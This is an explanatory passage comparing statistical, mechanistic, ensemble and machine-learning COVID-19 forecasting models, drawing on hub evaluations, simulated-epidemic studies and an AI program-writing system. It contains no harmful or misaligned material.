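Average scores can make one type of model look worse than another because it was used to forecast at harder times. Suppose a statistical model and a mechanistic model both score 0.2 in a calm week and 0.6 in a surge week, where lower is better. If the statistical model covers 80 calm weeks and 20 surge weeks, it averages 0.28. If the mechanistic model covers 50 of each, it averages 0.40, even though it forecasts both kinds of week equally well.

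In *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy*, Sherratt and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this effect. They used 181,851 predictions of cases and deaths made between March 2021 and March 2023 by 47 models in the European hub. They classed the models as agent-based (individual-based), mechanistic, semi-mechanistic, statistical or other. Before calculating the WIS, they took logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes so that a forecast of double the actual number counts about the same in Malta as in Germany. They then fitted a statistical model to the scores that allowed for the country, the date, the state of the epidemic, the horizon and differences between individual models.

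Some types of model appeared better than others before these adjustments, but there was little systematic difference afterwards. Models built for a single country did slightly better than those that covered several, but the evidence for this was weak. Much of the variation between models remained unexplained.

This result undermines the short-term half of the advice from May 2020. If statistical models had a large inherent advantage over a few weeks, two years of European forecasts should have shown it. But the analysis could have missed a modest advantage, because it divided only 47 models among five types and, as Sherratt and colleagues warn, its adjustment was probably incomplete. The hub's forecasts went no further than four weeks, so they don't test the other half of the advice.

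Types of model with similar average scores can carry different risks. *Relating forecast performance to methodology*, an earlier draft by Sherratt, Grah and colleagues, evaluated only death forecasts, from 39 models. Mechanistic models had the widest range of results. Some beat the hub's ensemble, and others did up to three times worse. An agency that had to pick one model without knowing its record would therefore take a larger risk with a mechanistic one.

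### Fourteen models and 324 simulated epidemics

Evaluations of real forecasts cannot separate the effect of a model's type from the effect of the people who chose it, and they cover only one pandemic. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) avoided both problems by running 14 models themselves on simulated outbreaks. Two models fitted exponential curves. Five were autoregressive, meaning they predicted from previous days' values, and the simplest, a seven-day average, was the baseline. The other seven were SIR- or SEIR-type models.

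Béchade and colleagues simulated the outbreaks with Covasim, an individual-based model, using a population of a million people. They halved, kept or doubled each of four properties of the disease, such as the chance that a case becomes severe, which gave 81 combinations. They ran each combination with four patterns of mobility, including one with sudden lockdowns, which made 324 epidemics. Every 20 days, each forecasting model used the data so far to predict the number of hospital patients 7 and 14 days later.

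The table shows some of the average ranks by WIS, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. The last two columns come from a second test on real hospital data from 2020 in Sweden, France, Belgium, the Czech Republic and the United States. Those ranks also include ensembles, so comparing the two horizons is safer than comparing the two sets of data.

| Model | Simulated, 7 days | Simulated, 14 days | Real, 7 days | Real, 14 days |
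|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, with infections and mobility (VAR) | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Autoregressive, hospital data only (ARIMA) | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Autoregressive, Bayesian regression | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIR with mobility | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SIR, both recovery rates fixed | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SIR, both recovery rates estimated | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
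| Seven-day average | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

On the simulated epidemics, all seven mechanistic models ranked higher for 14-day forecasts than for 7-day forecasts, while the four autoregressive models other than the baseline ranked lower. This agrees with Holmdahl and Buckee's view that representing transmission matters more for longer-range forecasts, though two weeks is still well within the range they assigned to statistical models.

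However, a model can rise in rank only if another falls. The seven-day average, which does not model transmission, also rose, so part of the mechanistic models' gain came from the autoregressive models getting worse. Every model was less accurate at the longer horizon. The typical error of the SEIR model with mobility rose from 21% to 41%, while that of the first model in the table rose from 31% to 110%. An exponential curve had the smallest average percentage error at both horizons, 17% and 39%, but its intervals were often far too wide.

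Comparing the two SIR rows shows how much biological knowledge helped the model. In the first, Béchade and colleagues gave the model the simulation's true average recovery times, 8 days for ordinary cases and 18 for severe ones. In the second, the model had to estimate them. Using the true times improved the 14-day rank by WIS only from 0.46 to 0.44, and worsened it from 0.41 to 0.47 when they scored the central forecasts alone.

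A model with the wrong recovery rate can still make a good short forecast, because the forecast depends mainly on the current growth rate, which the model can match anyway. A wrong value can even improve the forecast if it offsets another fault in the equations. But models with the same growth rate can disagree about whether halving contacts would stop the epidemic, so a good two-week forecast is weak evidence that the model will correctly predict the effect of a policy.

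An autoregressive model had the best average rank by WIS at both horizons, even though the source of the data, Covasim, should have favoured the mechanistic models. In Covasim, infection passes through contacts and recovery removes people from the epidemic, roughly as in the SIR equations, and hospital reports are never late. The autoregressive model did have perfect daily counts of infections, which no real forecaster has, and its accuracy fell when Béchade and colleagues delayed those counts or added noise.

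On the real data, the mechanistic models' relative gain almost disappeared. Between 7 and 14 days, three of the seven moved up, three moved down and one stayed where it was. At 14 days, only one of the 13 other models, an SIR model, had a smaller percentage error than the seven-day average (31% compared with 38%). Because the gain depends on simulated data and does not clearly reappear in the five real epidemics, it gives the May 2020 proposal only limited support.

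The best model also depended on the stage of the simulated epidemic. The autoregressive model with infections and mobility performed very well while infections were growing fast, with an average rank of 0.13 or better for 14-day forecasts. When Rt was below 0.5, the SEIR model with mobility was best. This suggests choosing a model by the stage of the epidemic as well as by the forecast horizon.

### Why ensembles do well

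Cramer and colleagues' ensemble beat every model that contributed to it on average, although it made the single best forecast less often than any of them. It ranked in the top half for more than three quarters of its forecasts and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. In Europe, the ensemble scored better than 83% of the individual models' case forecasts and 91% of their death forecasts.

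An average does well because models make different mistakes. Suppose 100 people die, and two models forecast 80 and 130. Their squared errors are 400 and 900, an average of 650. The mean forecast is 105, with a squared error of only 25. The difference, 625, is the squared distance of each forecast from their mean. This holds for any set of forecasts:

squared error of the mean = average squared error − average squared distance from the mean

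The mean can therefore never do worse than the models' average performance, and it improves on that average most when the models disagree. It can still do worse than the best model, but nobody knows in advance which model that will be. In Cramer's evaluation, every model was the most accurate for some combination of place and week.

A single extreme forecast can distort the mean of a group of forecasts. If five models forecast 60, 80, 90, 130 and 400 deaths and 100 people die, the mean is 152 but the median is 90. Both hubs started with the mean and switched to the median, the American one in July 2020 and the European one a year later. Sherratt and colleagues found that the choice between mean and median mattered more than any scheme for giving better models more weight. In the American hub, more complex methods were slightly more accurate but less consistent.

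Béchade and colleagues tried a more flexible ensemble, using the five best models for the current level of Rt. It was the best ensemble on simulated epidemics, but on real ones the plain median had a better average rank in three of four comparisons. At 14 days the median's error was 27%, lower than any single model's, including the one that had beaten the baseline.

Combining forecasts does not correct an error that all the models share. If every team assumes that current behaviour will continue, every forecast will miss the same turning point, and so will the median. This is probably why the American ensemble's forecasts were too low when waves were rising. An ensemble is also not always the most accurate option. According to the systematic review *Computational models predicting the early development of the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*, different individual models did best in a study of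 Germany and Poland during the second wave.

In the simulated epidemics, Béchade and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.51 between the spread of the 14 forecasts and the later error of their median. The error was usually small when the models agreed closely, but it could be large or small when they disagreed. A planner could keep more beds in reserve when the spread is wide, although Béchade and colleagues want further tests before anyone relies on spread as a warning.

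For short-term forecasts, the success of ensembles means that an agency that can collect many forecasts does not have to choose between statistical and mechanistic models. It has a reason to include both, because models built in the same way are more likely to be wrong at the same time.

### Machine-learning forecasters

Machine-learning models are mostly statistical models with many more parameters, fitted to past data without equations for infection. In Cramer's evaluation, they performed reasonably well but were not the best. Georgia Tech's neural network had 25% less error than the baseline, while the leading SEIR-type model had 37% less.

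Some teams combined the two approaches. DeepGLEAM used a neural network to correct the errors of GLEAM, Northeastern University's large simulation. The two models' central forecasts were equally accurate relative to the baseline. The correction raised the coverage of the 95% intervals from 71% to 91%, but it made the 50% intervals too wide, so that they captured 70% of outcomes. DeepGLEAM's relative WIS was 0.83, slightly worse than GLEAM's 0.77, but the difference may not be meaningful because the models did not forecast exactly the same weeks.

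A more recent approach uses AI to write the forecasting program. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2026) describes ERA, a system that produces many versions of a program and keeps improving those that score well. Its developers tested it on the American hub's current task, forecasting weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 states and territories, and scored the forecasts by WIS. In the paper's 2025 preprint, 14 of the resulting models outperformed the hub's ensemble.

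The test was retrospective and used data available on 1 May 2025, so the programs may have learned from counts that officials had already corrected, while the hub's teams had to work with the first reports. The strongest individual models that ERA had to beat included a classic autoregressive model, a machine-learning model built from decision trees, and a mechanistic model that estimates Rt and uses a renewal equation.
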